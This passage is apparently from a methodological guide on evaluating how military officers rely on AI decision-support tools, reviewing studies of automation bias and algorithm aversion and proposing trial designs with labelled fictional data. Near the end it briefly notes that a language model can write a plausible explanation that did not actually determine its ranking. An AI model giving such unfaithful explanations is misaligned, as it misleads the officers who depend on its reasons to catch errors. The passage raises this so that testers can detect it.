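To separate these reasons, testers can show the same options with the same figures and change only the order, so that each option appears first for a third of the officers. Half the officers see the heading "ranked by the tool" and the other half see "listed in random order". The results for option B might look like this:

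| Heading | Chose B when listed first | Chose B when listed last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in random order | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| Ranked by the tool | 60% | 35% | 25 points |

Being at the top accounts for 5 points of B's advantage, and the belief that the tool ranked B first accounts for the other 20. Testers would need about 60 independent choices for each position to have an 80% chance of detecting the 25-point difference, but about 1,500 to have the same chance of detecting the 5-point one. A small trial could therefore miss a real effect of position.

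Following a ranking is sensible if the ranking is good, so testers should record the regret when the shuffled order puts a poor option first, and note which row each officer chose. An officer who skips a bad top row and picks a good second row has rejected the tool's recommendation but used its table well. Testers also need to tell the officers afterwards that some rankings were false.

### Leaving out the best option

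Another version of the table tests whether officers notice that the best option is missing. Testers can reuse the mission with separate deadlines of 6 hours for the urgent supplies and 24 hours for the rest, and show some officers options A, B and C but not D, the repaired split delivery. Every answer form in the trial should have a blank row where officers can write their own plan. If the row appeared only when the best option was missing, officers could tell from the form that something had been left out.

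In a fictional result, 40 officers work without a table and another 40 see the incomplete one. In the first group, 12 officers propose a split delivery at first, and 13 do after a second look. In the second group, 12 propose it before they see the table, and only 7 of those 12, and nobody else, propose it afterwards. The other five have dropped a better plan than any in the table, and each of them who switches to A incurs the $630,000 regret calculated earlier.

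The first choices show that the other 28 officers never thought of a split delivery, so the incomplete table didn't cause them to abandon it. Adding a group whose table includes D would show how many such officers a complete table could help. With 40 officers in each group, a final difference of 13 to 7 could still be due to chance, so testers should repeat the exercise with other missions and other missing options.

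### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues used the two-step method with future US Army officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed the survey. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from the 9,000-person survey that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

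After five practice rounds, each participant completed ten timed tasks. In each task, they used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

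Of the study's nine conditions, four gave AI advice, four gave human advice, and one gave no advice. The advice was wrong in half of the conditions that gave it. Participants who got no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so the study can't show how often participants would have changed their answers after a second look alone.

The main results cover AI advice in the five easier tasks, where participants could check the answer from the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets rejected correct advice, which the researchers call "algorithm aversion", in 44.4% of trials, and civilians did so in 45.1%. The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as averse to algorithms.

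### What the aversion figure counts

The conclusion about aversion depends on which trials the researchers counted. They describe selecting cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals suggest otherwise. The number of easy trials in which cadets received AI advice should have been about:

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

Because there were two possible answers and the advice was wrong half the time, the AI should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of the easy trials with AI advice, or 262. But the cadets' rates are based on 516 trials, which is close to the total number of such trials. The civilians' rates are based on 1,592 trials, which is also close to their total of 1,560 by the same calculation.

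If so, the denominator of each percentage includes both right-advice and wrong-advice trials. The table shows the rates recalculated on the assumption that half of the trials had right advice and half had wrong advice. These rates are estimates from the published totals and do not appear in the paper.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
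| As a share of all trials (published) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of wrong-advice trials (estimate) | 8% | 18% |
| "Rejected" right advice | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all trials (published) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of right-advice trials (estimate) | 89% | 90% |

The estimates for wrong advice almost match the adjusted rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. The adjusted rates are about twice the raw rates, mainly because the statistical model used only trials with wrong advice.

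The estimates for right advice look implausible as a measure of distrust, because they would mean that cadets rejected right advice almost nine times out of ten. More likely, the researchers counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to it. A cadet who was already right, received right advice and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting it. None of the three sets of definitions that Raees and Papangelis compare would treat that cadet as relying too little on the AI.

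The first answers would show how many cadets this affects, but the study's appendix doesn't break the trials down by first answer. A rough estimate is possible from the practice rounds, where cadets got 77% right. If they did as well in the easy tasks, they started with the right answer in about 199 of their 258 trials with correct advice. That leaves about 59 trials in which they needed the advice, and they rejected it in 30 of those, or about half. Civilians got 52% right in practice, little better than guessing. The same calculation suggests they rejected correct advice in about 80% of the trials where they needed it.

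On these assumptions, the cadets were much less averse than the civilians, a difference that the similar figures of 44.4% and 45.1% don't show. But the practice rounds had no time limit and showed the aircraft clearly, so the cadets may have been less accurate in the tasks themselves. If only 60% of their first answers were right in the easy tasks, their rejection rate would be about 72%, much closer to the civilians'.

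Across all ten tasks, the AI should have contradicted cadets about 524 times, so the total of 516 may instead include disagreements from the hard tasks. At least 44% of the cadets' first answers in those trials would then have been wrong, which is possible if the hard tasks were very hard. According to the paper, however, the analysis covers only the easier tasks. A table of first answers, advice and final answers would settle the question.

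### How far the West Point result applies

The finding on automation bias is stronger, because the gap between cadets and civilians also appears in the model that uses only wrong advice. But it is based on 20 harmful switches by cadets. The 95% interval for the adjusted rate is 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians.

The cause of the gap is less clear. The civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries. The researchers argue that the surveys are comparable because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. But willingness to trust an AI may have changed in those three years.

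The experiment also did not train anyone. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the evidence, since cadets differ from civilians in many ways besides training. In the article, Horowitz says the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing testing. They see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is reasonable, but in this experiment both kinds were wrong equally often. The result therefore shows that cadets responded to the description, but not whether they could tell reliable advice from unreliable advice.

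The researchers acknowledge that the study could not measure errors of omission, such as missing a problem that the AI didn't flag. Participants also worked alone, without a commander or staff waiting for an answer. A trial with option tables could add some of that pressure by telling a random half of the officers that their commander already favours the top row, then comparing how often each half rejects that row when it is wrong.

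## What trials with military personnel have found

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but they were students identifying aircraft in pictures. Other researchers have worked with senior officers, or with a copy of software already in military use. Some found people reluctant to accept advice from AI, some found certain people too ready to accept it, and some found hardly any effect. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the researchers defining reliance differently.

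### Approving less when the advice comes from software

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July, describes two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, more than eight times as many participants as the West Point study. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran the experiments and built a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. They planned to show people intelligence from either an AI or human analysts and see which source people deferred to more, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

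In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants in a study were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from AI software. The gap was largest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

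The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, calls the evidence of aversion strong. Strong evidence of a gap is not the same as evidence of a large gap, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives its size. A rough calculation shows how small it could be. Suppose each experiment had about 1,000 participants, half for each source, and each person made one decision. The researchers would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 9 percentage points:

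2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.09

Here 500 is the number of people in each group, and 0.5 is the approval rate at which the estimate is least precise. If each person made several decisions, the experiments could have detected a smaller gap. A headquarters would want to know about a gap of 9 points, but a gap that size would fall far short of showing that officers ignore the tool.

The larger gap in high-harm cases has at least two possible explanations. People may trust software less when more is at stake. Or they may trust it slightly less all the time, and the difference only affects their decision when a mistake would be costly. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is sound, b the benefit of acting on a sound one, and h the harm from acting on a faulty one. Acting is worthwhile if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h, which means:

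p > h ÷ (b + h)

Suppose an officer believes that human planners are right 90% of the time and the tool 80%. If a faulty convoy plan would do as much harm as a sound one would do good, the threshold for approval is 50%, and the officer approves plans from both. If the convoy's route is also a town's only evacuation road, a faulty plan might do six times as much harm, which raises the threshold to 86%. The officer then approves only the human's plan, although his opinion of the tool hasn't changed. Testers can distinguish the two explanations by asking officers how likely each recommendation is to be right, in both low-harm and high-harm missions.

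An older study of drones found a similar pattern. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) describes work by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald on the soldiers who coordinate air support for ground troops. These soldiers preferred aircraft with a pilot on board when troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings.

The preference for a human source can depend on how the adviser is described. In the aircraft task that the West Point study later reused, Horowitz and Kahn compared advice from an AI with advice from a human analyst. People changed their answers more often for the human when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but more often for the AI when it was described as still undergoing testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished program to do better than an unfinished analyst. A tester who ran only one of these versions could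 report a preference for either humans or machines, so the description of the tool belongs in the results.

### People who know a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how reliance on AI changes with knowledge of it. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States, and scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1. Two quiz questions counted for a fifth of the score. Familiarity with AI, for example from the news or friends, counted for two fifths, and so did experience, such as programming or using an application the person recognised as AI.

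Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people changed their answer after advice from the AI. In their statistical model, people with no background did so 20% of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25% among people with some background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

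The drop in reliance at the highest scores is weaker than it looks, because very few respondents scored that high. The average score was 0.23, three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, and the highest score was about 0.9. The published coefficients produce the 16% figure only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9 they give about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no background. The score at which reliance peaks is also uncertain. In the raw averages it is close to the average score, but in the fitted model it is about 0.42, higher than more than three quarters of respondents scored. The most reliant people may therefore know "a little" about AI or more than most, depending on the analysis.

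A larger problem is that changing an answer isn't necessarily a sign of over-reliance. About half the advice was wrong, so some changes corrected a mistake and others introduced one. People who got none of the five practice aircraft right changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The first group had good reason to change more answers, because they had just learned that they were bad at the task.

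An appendix comes closer to measuring how well people used advice. It calculates the share of corrections among all changes that either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Among people who had done poorly in practice, this share rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence than the curve for the claim that knowledge helps people use advice well, but the measure leaves out advice that people ignored. Someone who makes seven good changes and three bad ones scores 70%, while someone who makes 14 of each scores 50%, despite using twice as much of the good advice.

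The survey also can't show that teaching people about AI would change how they behave, because it didn't assign respondents their backgrounds, and people who program may differ from others in many ways that the model doesn't include. The model also excluded about a third of the 39,903 observations with AI advice, leaving 26,214, probably because some respondents skipped questions on matters such as political views.

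An evaluator can still record each officer's experience with AI and report the results by group. But a trial of 40 officers would be far too small to detect a difference such as 20% versus 25%, because that requires nearly 1,100 independent decisions in each group.

### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The colleges select these officers carefully, and future generals and admirals come from among them. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enhanced technology in a hypothetical war and rated their trust in working with it from 1 (strongly distrust) to 5 (strongly trust).

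The descriptions varied at random in nine attributes, including how accurate the technology was, whether a human supervised it and how many civilian casualties it might cause. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate the effect of each attribute separately.

Officers trusted the technology more when it had a non-lethal use such as gathering intelligence, when a human supervised it, and when it rarely misidentified things. They also rated it higher when it reduced civilian casualties, protected friendly forces and contributed more to the mission. Compliance with international law also raised trust, even when officers learned that China or Russia was adopting similar technology. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

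Lushenko's account gives the direction of these effects but not their size in points. An evaluator would need the sizes to decide what to fix first, since halving a tool's error rate and adding a human check may cost very different amounts.

Lushenko also used a conjoint experiment at the two colleges to study AI that supports strategic deliberations, such as those in a crisis. This use is closer to what a planning tool does. Technical features, operational features and oversight again shaped officers' trust.

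In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey on battlefield technology to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. Age may explain the difference, but so may the senior officers' decades of experience with equipment that did not work as promised.

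Because each officer rated nine descriptions, the design is better for comparing attributes of the systems than for comparing groups of people. An officer who dislikes all new technology will rate all nine low, so the dislike cancels out when Lushenko compares a supervised system with an unsupervised one, but not when he compares officers with cadets. For comparing groups, the more than 800 ratings from the war colleges are the opinions of fewer than 100 people, and he acknowledges that they don't represent the US military as a whole.

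The ratings also mix confidence in the tool with approval of its use. An officer may rate a system 2 out of 5 because nobody oversees it, while believing that its answers are usually right. The same officer might follow its advice when tired and short of time. Testers who collect such ratings should therefore compare them with what the officers do. If officers who rate a tool 2 choose its top-ranked course of action as often as those who rate it 4, the rating is a poor guide to reliance.

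### Labels that made no detectable difference

Experiments in Australia tested vision AI, which gives less advice than an option table does. It finds and tracks objects on a screen and labels each one, for example as a building, a vehicle or a person. Some people hope that such software will prevent mistakes when soldiers have little time or information, while others fear that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that the AI's input had no detectable effect on people's decisions about whether to shoot.

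The strength of a result like this depends on how many people took part. By the same formula as before, a trial with 50 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 28 points. With 500 in each group, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of 9 points. A small trial that finds no difference may therefore have missed an effect that any commander would consider large.

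Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. If correct labels lead 10 people in 100 to a better choice and wrong labels lead 10 others to a worse one, the average stays the same even though the software has influenced 20 decisions. Reporting choices separately for correct and wrong labels would reveal both effects.

A label also leaves more of the decision to the person than a ranked table does. In the resupply example, a labelling tool would mark a bridge as weak but propose no route. An officer who has to work out what the weak bridge means for the convoy may think harder than one who only has to accept or reject option B. The Australian result therefore gives little reason to expect a ranked table to have no effect.

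### One group of officers, three different verdicts

A hypothetical trial shows how the same officers can appear averse to AI on one measure and biased towards it on another. The officers review 100 convoy plans that they believe came from an AI tool and a matching set of 100 that they believe came from human planners. In each set, 80 plans are sound and 20 contain a fault that the officers could find.

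| Plans approved | From the tool | From human planners |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans (80) | 68 | 74 |
| Faulty plans (20) | 10 | 14 |
| All plans (100) | 78 | 88 |

*Black Box Warfare* compared approval for the two sources. By that measure, these officers are averse to the tool, because they approve 10 fewer of its plans than of the other source's. Another measure of aversion is the share of sound advice they reject, which here is 15% (12 of 80 plans). The West Point study's aversion figure was meant to measure something like this. A survey like Lushenko's would add a trust rating, which might be 2 or 4 out of 5 and still be consistent with the table.

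If officers approve half of a tool's faulty plans, a trial with seeded errors would show serious over-reliance. But if they approve an even larger share of faulty plans from people, comparing the two sources would not reveal the problem. *Black Box Warfare* reports "no evidence of automation bias", which may mean only that participants did not favour the software over human analysts. They could still have approved too many recommendations from both, so the finding should not reassure a commander who wants to know how many bad recommendations will get through.

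The choice of measure affects what a headquarters does next. If it trained these officers to treat the tool's plans like those of human planners, they would approve six more sound plans and four more faulty ones. That would be worthwhile only if the harm from a faulty plan were less than 1.5 times the benefit of a sound one. When a faulty plan can leave a base without water, the headquarters would do better to make the officers more careful with human plans.

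If the human planners in an experiment are more accurate than the software, officers should approve more of the humans' plans. Testers can call a lower approval rate for the software's plans aversion only if the software and the planners are equally accurate and the officers have had a fair chance to learn that.

### Patriot and the Vincennes

Accidents in real operations have involved both kinds of error. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the component that distinguishes friendly aircraft from threats. They describe simultaneous human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. Established practice also favoured the automated settings.

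This is usually treated as an example of automation bias, but an operator who leaves the system on automatic because the unit always does so may not particularly trust it, and could even report low trust in a survey. Testers who want to detect this kind of reliance have to examine the headquarters' procedures as well as its people. If the top-ranked option became the plan unless somebody objected within five minutes, even officers who disliked the planning tool would rely on it heavily.

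The other well-known case is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case where algorithm aversion did as much damage as automation bias could. They say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own wrong judgement.

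That interpretation depends on what the crew noticed. If they saw a correct identification and dismissed it, they rejected good advice. If they misread or missed correct information on a screen, they made a different mistake, and telling them to trust the system more might not have helped. In a trial, testers can distinguish the two by asking an officer, immediately after the decision, what the tool recommended.

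An article from Georgia Tech (2026) argues that the successes and failures of decision-support systems in war depend more on organisations than on technology. The Patriot accidents fit that view well. But two famous disasters can't show how often crews accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, because nobody writes up the cases where a crew judged the advice correctly and nothing happened.

### The dispute over Lavender

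The most contested recent evidence concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of armed groups. One described spending about 20 seconds on each check and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". They also described an internal assessment that about one identification in ten was wrong, a figure that no independent body has audited.

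The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and says that a person's presence in it does not by itself make an attack lawful. According to an article in the law magazine JUSTICE, the military's procedures require a trained analyst to identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. These statements describe the rules, whereas the officers described what they said happened in practice.

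Citing a 2024 press investigation, Kahn and colleagues also write that early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, people senior to the officers who checked the software's output made the main decision about how far to rely on it.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* gives more weight to the reports of checks lasting under a minute, and attributes them to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce and approve many targets, and fatigue. Each cause would need a different remedy, and the length of a check can't show which one was responsible. Nor can it show whether the check was adequate, since twenty seconds may be plenty to compare a truck's weight with a bridge's limit but far too little to review a whole convoy plan. Judging adequacy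 requires measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch.

Even if the officers' account is accurate, it may not contradict *Black Box Warfare*. The experiment compared software with human analysts, and nobody has published how long the same officers would have spent on a human analyst's recommendation under the same pressure. Survey participants also don't have a commander demanding results or hundreds more cases waiting. The experiments came after Lavender was in the news, which may have made participants more suspicious of such software than officers were in 2023.

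A high volume of plans can shorten officers' checks, whatever they think of AI. An officer who receives 100 resupply plans in a day and spends five minutes on each needs 8 hours and 20 minutes. With only one hour available, the officer has 36 seconds per plan. Testers can measure this effect by having officers review plans for a full day at the expected pace, with the same number of seeded errors in the morning and the afternoon.

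Shereshevsky considers the speed and scale of these systems a deeper risk than automation bias, though he says this argument rests on theory, not data. He worries that an armed force that once lacked the capacity to attack every lawful target may gain it. The tool would then have changed what the force does, even if every recommendation were correct and every officer well calibrated. A trial that scores one decision at a time would not detect that change.

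### From one recommendation to a ranked table

Participants in these experiments approved or refused a strike, said which side an aircraft belonged to, decided whether to shoot, or rated their trust in a technology. None had to choose from a ranked list of plans. In a choice between two answers, rejecting the wrong one gives the right one, but choosing from a ranked list is harder. If only one of three plans is good, an officer who spots a fault in the top plan and then picks one of the other two at random will still be wrong half the time.

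Aversion may also take a different form when the tool presents a table. An officer who distrusts the tool can show independence by choosing the second row, but that row came from the same tool and may rest on the same wrong fuel figure. A yes-or-no measure would count this as rejecting the AI's advice, even though the officer still chose from the tool's options. The experiments also don't show whether officers would notice that the split delivery was missing from the table.

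Participants in these experiments made their judgements as individuals, whereas a commander chooses a course of action with a staff. More people could make errors easier to catch. If three officers check a plan independently and each has a 40% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one notices it is:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

But if each officer assumes the others are checking, each one's chance of catching a fault might fall to 15%. The three together would then catch only 39% of faults, slightly fewer than one careful officer alone. More reviewers can also increase aversion. If each of the three wrongly objects to 10% of sound plans, and a single objection stops a plan, the staff will reject about 27% of sound plans.

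The Fort Leavenworth and DASH trials had military planners work with software in a more realistic setting, but they measured the speed and quality of the plans. They didn't plant errors and count how often the planners caught them, so they don't show how much the planners relied on the software.

One exercise could combine the two approaches. Testers could give small staffs the same set of option tables, telling half of the staffs that software wrote them and the other half that another headquarters did. Some tables would contain a deliberate error, such as a double-booked truck, and every answer form would have room for the staff's own plan. If each half had 12 staffs, each staff handled ten missions, and the correlation between decisions by the same staff were 0.1, each half would provide as much information as about 63 independent decisions. That would give testers a good chance of detecting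 a difference of 25 percentage points between the halves in how often staffs take the top row.

With four officers in each staff, the exercise would need 96 people, which is a lot for one headquarters but fewer than half the number of cadets in the West Point study. A staff college that already runs planning exercises could collect the decisions over several courses, provided it kept the software and missions the same.

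## How display, explanation and training change reliance

A staff college could use the same exercise to compare versions of the tool, since a headquarters can change the screen and the routine around it more easily than its officers. For the resupply mission, the simplest version would show only facts, such as the bridge's weight limit, the distances and the price of an aircraft. A second would list options A, B and C in random order, a third would rank them, and a fourth would show only option B. Roth and Schulte built a planning agent that offers several such levels of support, from none, to alternatives it doesn't evaluate, to a single proposal.

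Each step along this scale saves the officer work, but officers often notice faults while doing that work. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a paper on power grids, cites a finding by Onnasch and colleagues that errors have the most severe consequences in the most automated systems.

### A poor route through the storms

The most detailed experiment on this question is more than 30 years old and used a route optimiser. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots four problems in which bad weather blocked a planned flight. Ten pilots drew their own routes, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the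 computer also suggested a route as soon as the problem appeared.

In the third problem, the computer made a poor suggestion. It treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed flying between two severe thunderstorms that might have merged. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose that path, compared with three of those who could ask for a route and four of those who received the suggestion automatically.

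The researchers report no significance test for these counts. If the versions made no difference, a gap at least as wide as one versus four, in the same direction, would still appear about 15% of the time. A trial would need about 30 pilots per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 10% and 40%.

The pilots who received the suggestion did not accept it blindly. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who drew their own and three of those who could ask. But several rejected the better western route only because of turbulence in its last third, then took the computer's route by default. They showed no sign of considering how uncertain the forecast around it was. One of them later told the researchers that he would have preferred the western route.

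An officer could do the same with an option table by finding a fault in row 2 and returning to row 1 without checking it for faults. This officer would look diligent in a log of clicks, so testers should record which facts officers check about the option they finally choose.

Suggestions also helped. In the second problem, the northern route had a tailwind and the southern one a headwind. All ten pilots who received the northern suggestion went north. Of the ten who drew their own routes, four went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the map of winds.

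A headquarters can weigh these two effects with a short calculation. Taken at face value, the counts mean that a good suggestion prevents 40 mistakes per 100 pilots and a poor one causes 30. If a share e of the suggestions are poor, suggestions reduce the total number of mistakes when:

0.4 × (1 − e) > 0.3 × e

This holds as long as fewer than 57% of the suggestions are poor. But flying between growing thunderstorms is much worse than arriving eight minutes late. If it is 20 times as bad, the right side becomes 6e, and suggestions do more good than harm only if fewer than about 6% are poor. Ten pilots per group are too few to make these percentages reliable, but testers can put their own trial results into the same formula.

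The pilots were civilians who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, although they also averaged 1,800 hours in military aircraft. The researchers found no apparent link between experience and performance.

### Correcting a plan that someone else has started

In more recent work, people check a finished plan. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (2022), Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman asked 247 people recruited online to assign delivery trucks to regions. On each of four maps, a different simulated program proposed an assignment worth 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible score, and participants could revise it.

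Participants trusted the perfect program more than the worst one. They also performed significantly better with the perfect program than with any other. The researchers suggest that people stayed too close to the faulty proposals even when they distrusted them.

A simpler explanation is that anyone who accepts a perfect plan unchanged gets a perfect score. The experiment had no group that planned without a program, so it can't show whether a poor proposal is worse than none. The program's accuracy also explained less than 4% of the variation in people's results on the first two maps and had no significant effect on the last two.

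People who said they were familiar with algorithms or route planning trusted the programs more and did worse. Evaluators should therefore not let officers skip a trial just because they say they know such software well.

*Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (*Military Psychology*, 2024) tested software for planning routes to gather intelligence. When each map showed two routes at once, people who used the software tended to adopt simpler rules of thumb, which led to better routes. When each map showed one route, the software improved decisions directly and reduced the workload. The two displays appeared in separate experiments, so something other than the display may explain the difference. Still, the better routes that came from simpler rules are a reason not to count every shortcut as automation bias.

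### Putting the facts one click away

A screen can also show one recommendation and reveal the supporting facts only when the user presses a button. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) tested this arrangement with 100 young adults in a simulated command task. Participants had ten seconds to pair a friendly unit with an opposing one on a map, following fixed rules about distance. A program recommended a pairing, and participants could press a button to see the distances it was based on.

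Participants made the right choice 83% of the time without the program. With a program that was right 80% of the time, they made the right choice 89% of the time, which was better than either the participants or the program alone. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because everyone worked without the program first.

The researchers had selected two groups with different variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. One group pressed the button more often and was more accurate when the advice was wrong. The published averages give a rough size for that difference. The groups did about equally well when the advice was right, so their overall gap of 2.3 points must come almost entirely from the fifth of trials with wrong advice:

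2.3 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 11.5 points

A headquarters can use the button but not the gene. Requiring officers to press the button might not produce the same 11.5-point gain, since people who choose to check may differ in other ways from people who don't. Testers could find out by requiring half the officers to open the facts before they accept an option. They should also record how long this takes, because ten extra seconds hardly matter when planning a convoy but would have doubled the time allowed in this task.

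### What an explanation has to improve

An explanation shows how the program used the facts that the button displays. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two plans for sending an uncrewed vehicle to a search area. The plans differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. A program recommended one of the plans and was right 75% of the time. The task therefore resembles a two-row option table with a weighted decision matrix behind it.

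Each student used two screens. One showed how heavily the program had weighted each criterion. The other also showed which outside conditions the program had taken into account and their predicted effects on each plan. With the fuller screen, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. The researchers consulted the Australian defence organisation about the design, but the participants were undergraduates.

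Earlier results are less encouraging. In two studies by members of the same team, fuller explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, but mainly because they accepted more of the right advice. The explanations also made people more inclined to agree overall. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Bhaskara and colleagues and by Gegoff and colleagues. In the first, fuller explanations made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. In the second, explanations helped people reject wrong advice from a program they knew to be unreliable, but did not prevent over-reliance on a more reliable one. People may have stopped reading the explanations closely once they expected the advice to be right.

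To separate better judgement from greater willingness to agree, testers need the share of right advice that officers accept, H, and the share of wrong advice that they accept, F. A standard measure of how well people tell the two apart is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means officers accept right and wrong advice equally often. This table uses fictional data to compare three screens for a choice between two plans, one of which is right.

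| Screen | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Right choices if the tool is right 75% of the time | Right choices if the tool is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | 75% | 70% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 58% | 1.1 | 78% | 66% |
| Informative explanation | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | 85% | 80% |

The persuasive explanation makes officers agree with the tool more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. It raises their score from 75% to 78% with the better tool, because agreeing more often with a mostly correct tool produces more right answers, but it lowers their score with the worse tool. Researchers who report only overall accuracy with a good tool can therefore mistake persuasion for better judgement.

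The second experiment in *Black Box Warfare*, the study of Israeli military personnel, added explanatory information. A reader commenting on Schneier's post about the study wrote that participants saw three items of source data. According to the abstract, such features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

Less aversion means that approval of the software's recommendations moved closer to approval of the human analysts' recommendations. Either kind of explanation in the table could produce that change, and testers can tell the two kinds apart only by using recommendations they know to be right or wrong. The same comment lists vengefulness towards the adversary among the traits associated with higher approval, which is another reason not to treat approval as a measure of judgement.

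Testers can also give some officers an explanation with no content, such as "Option B offers a favourable balance of time and cost." If this raises acceptance as much as real reasons do, officers are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

An explanation can help an officer catch an error only if it exposes the error. Suppose the tool recommends a convoy route using an old bridge weight limit of 40 tonnes, while the mission papers give 20. If the explanation shows "bridge limit: 40 tonnes", the officer can check that figure against the papers. If it only describes the road as "suitable for the convoy", the officer can't see the mistake. Trials should include both errors that the explanation exposes and errors that it hides.

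With a language model, testers also have to check that the explanation reflects what determined the ranking, because the model can write a plausible reason that did not influence its choice. For example, if the explanation cites a bridge's weight limit, they can change the limit and see whether the ranking and the explanation change together.

Asking officers which explanation they like is a poor substitute for these tests. When Frame and colleagues asked people to rank three formats, 40% put a written explanation first, but annotated tables were the most popular format in the participants' written comments, also at about 40%. The paper reports preferences and ease of understanding, but not whether any format helped people correct a bad plan. Reading time also matters, because spending half a minute on source data for each option adds five minutes to a ten-row table.

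### Showing the tool's confidence

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested confidence labels. For about half the students, a label on each recommendation described the program as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels had no overall effect on how accurately students used the advice.

When the labels showed low confidence, the students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, so the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. They also took longer to decide.

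Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem in an older experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which a program advised pilots on dealing with ice in flight. Pilots who saw the program's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But a common strategy was to reject every low-confidence recommendation, including the correct ones.

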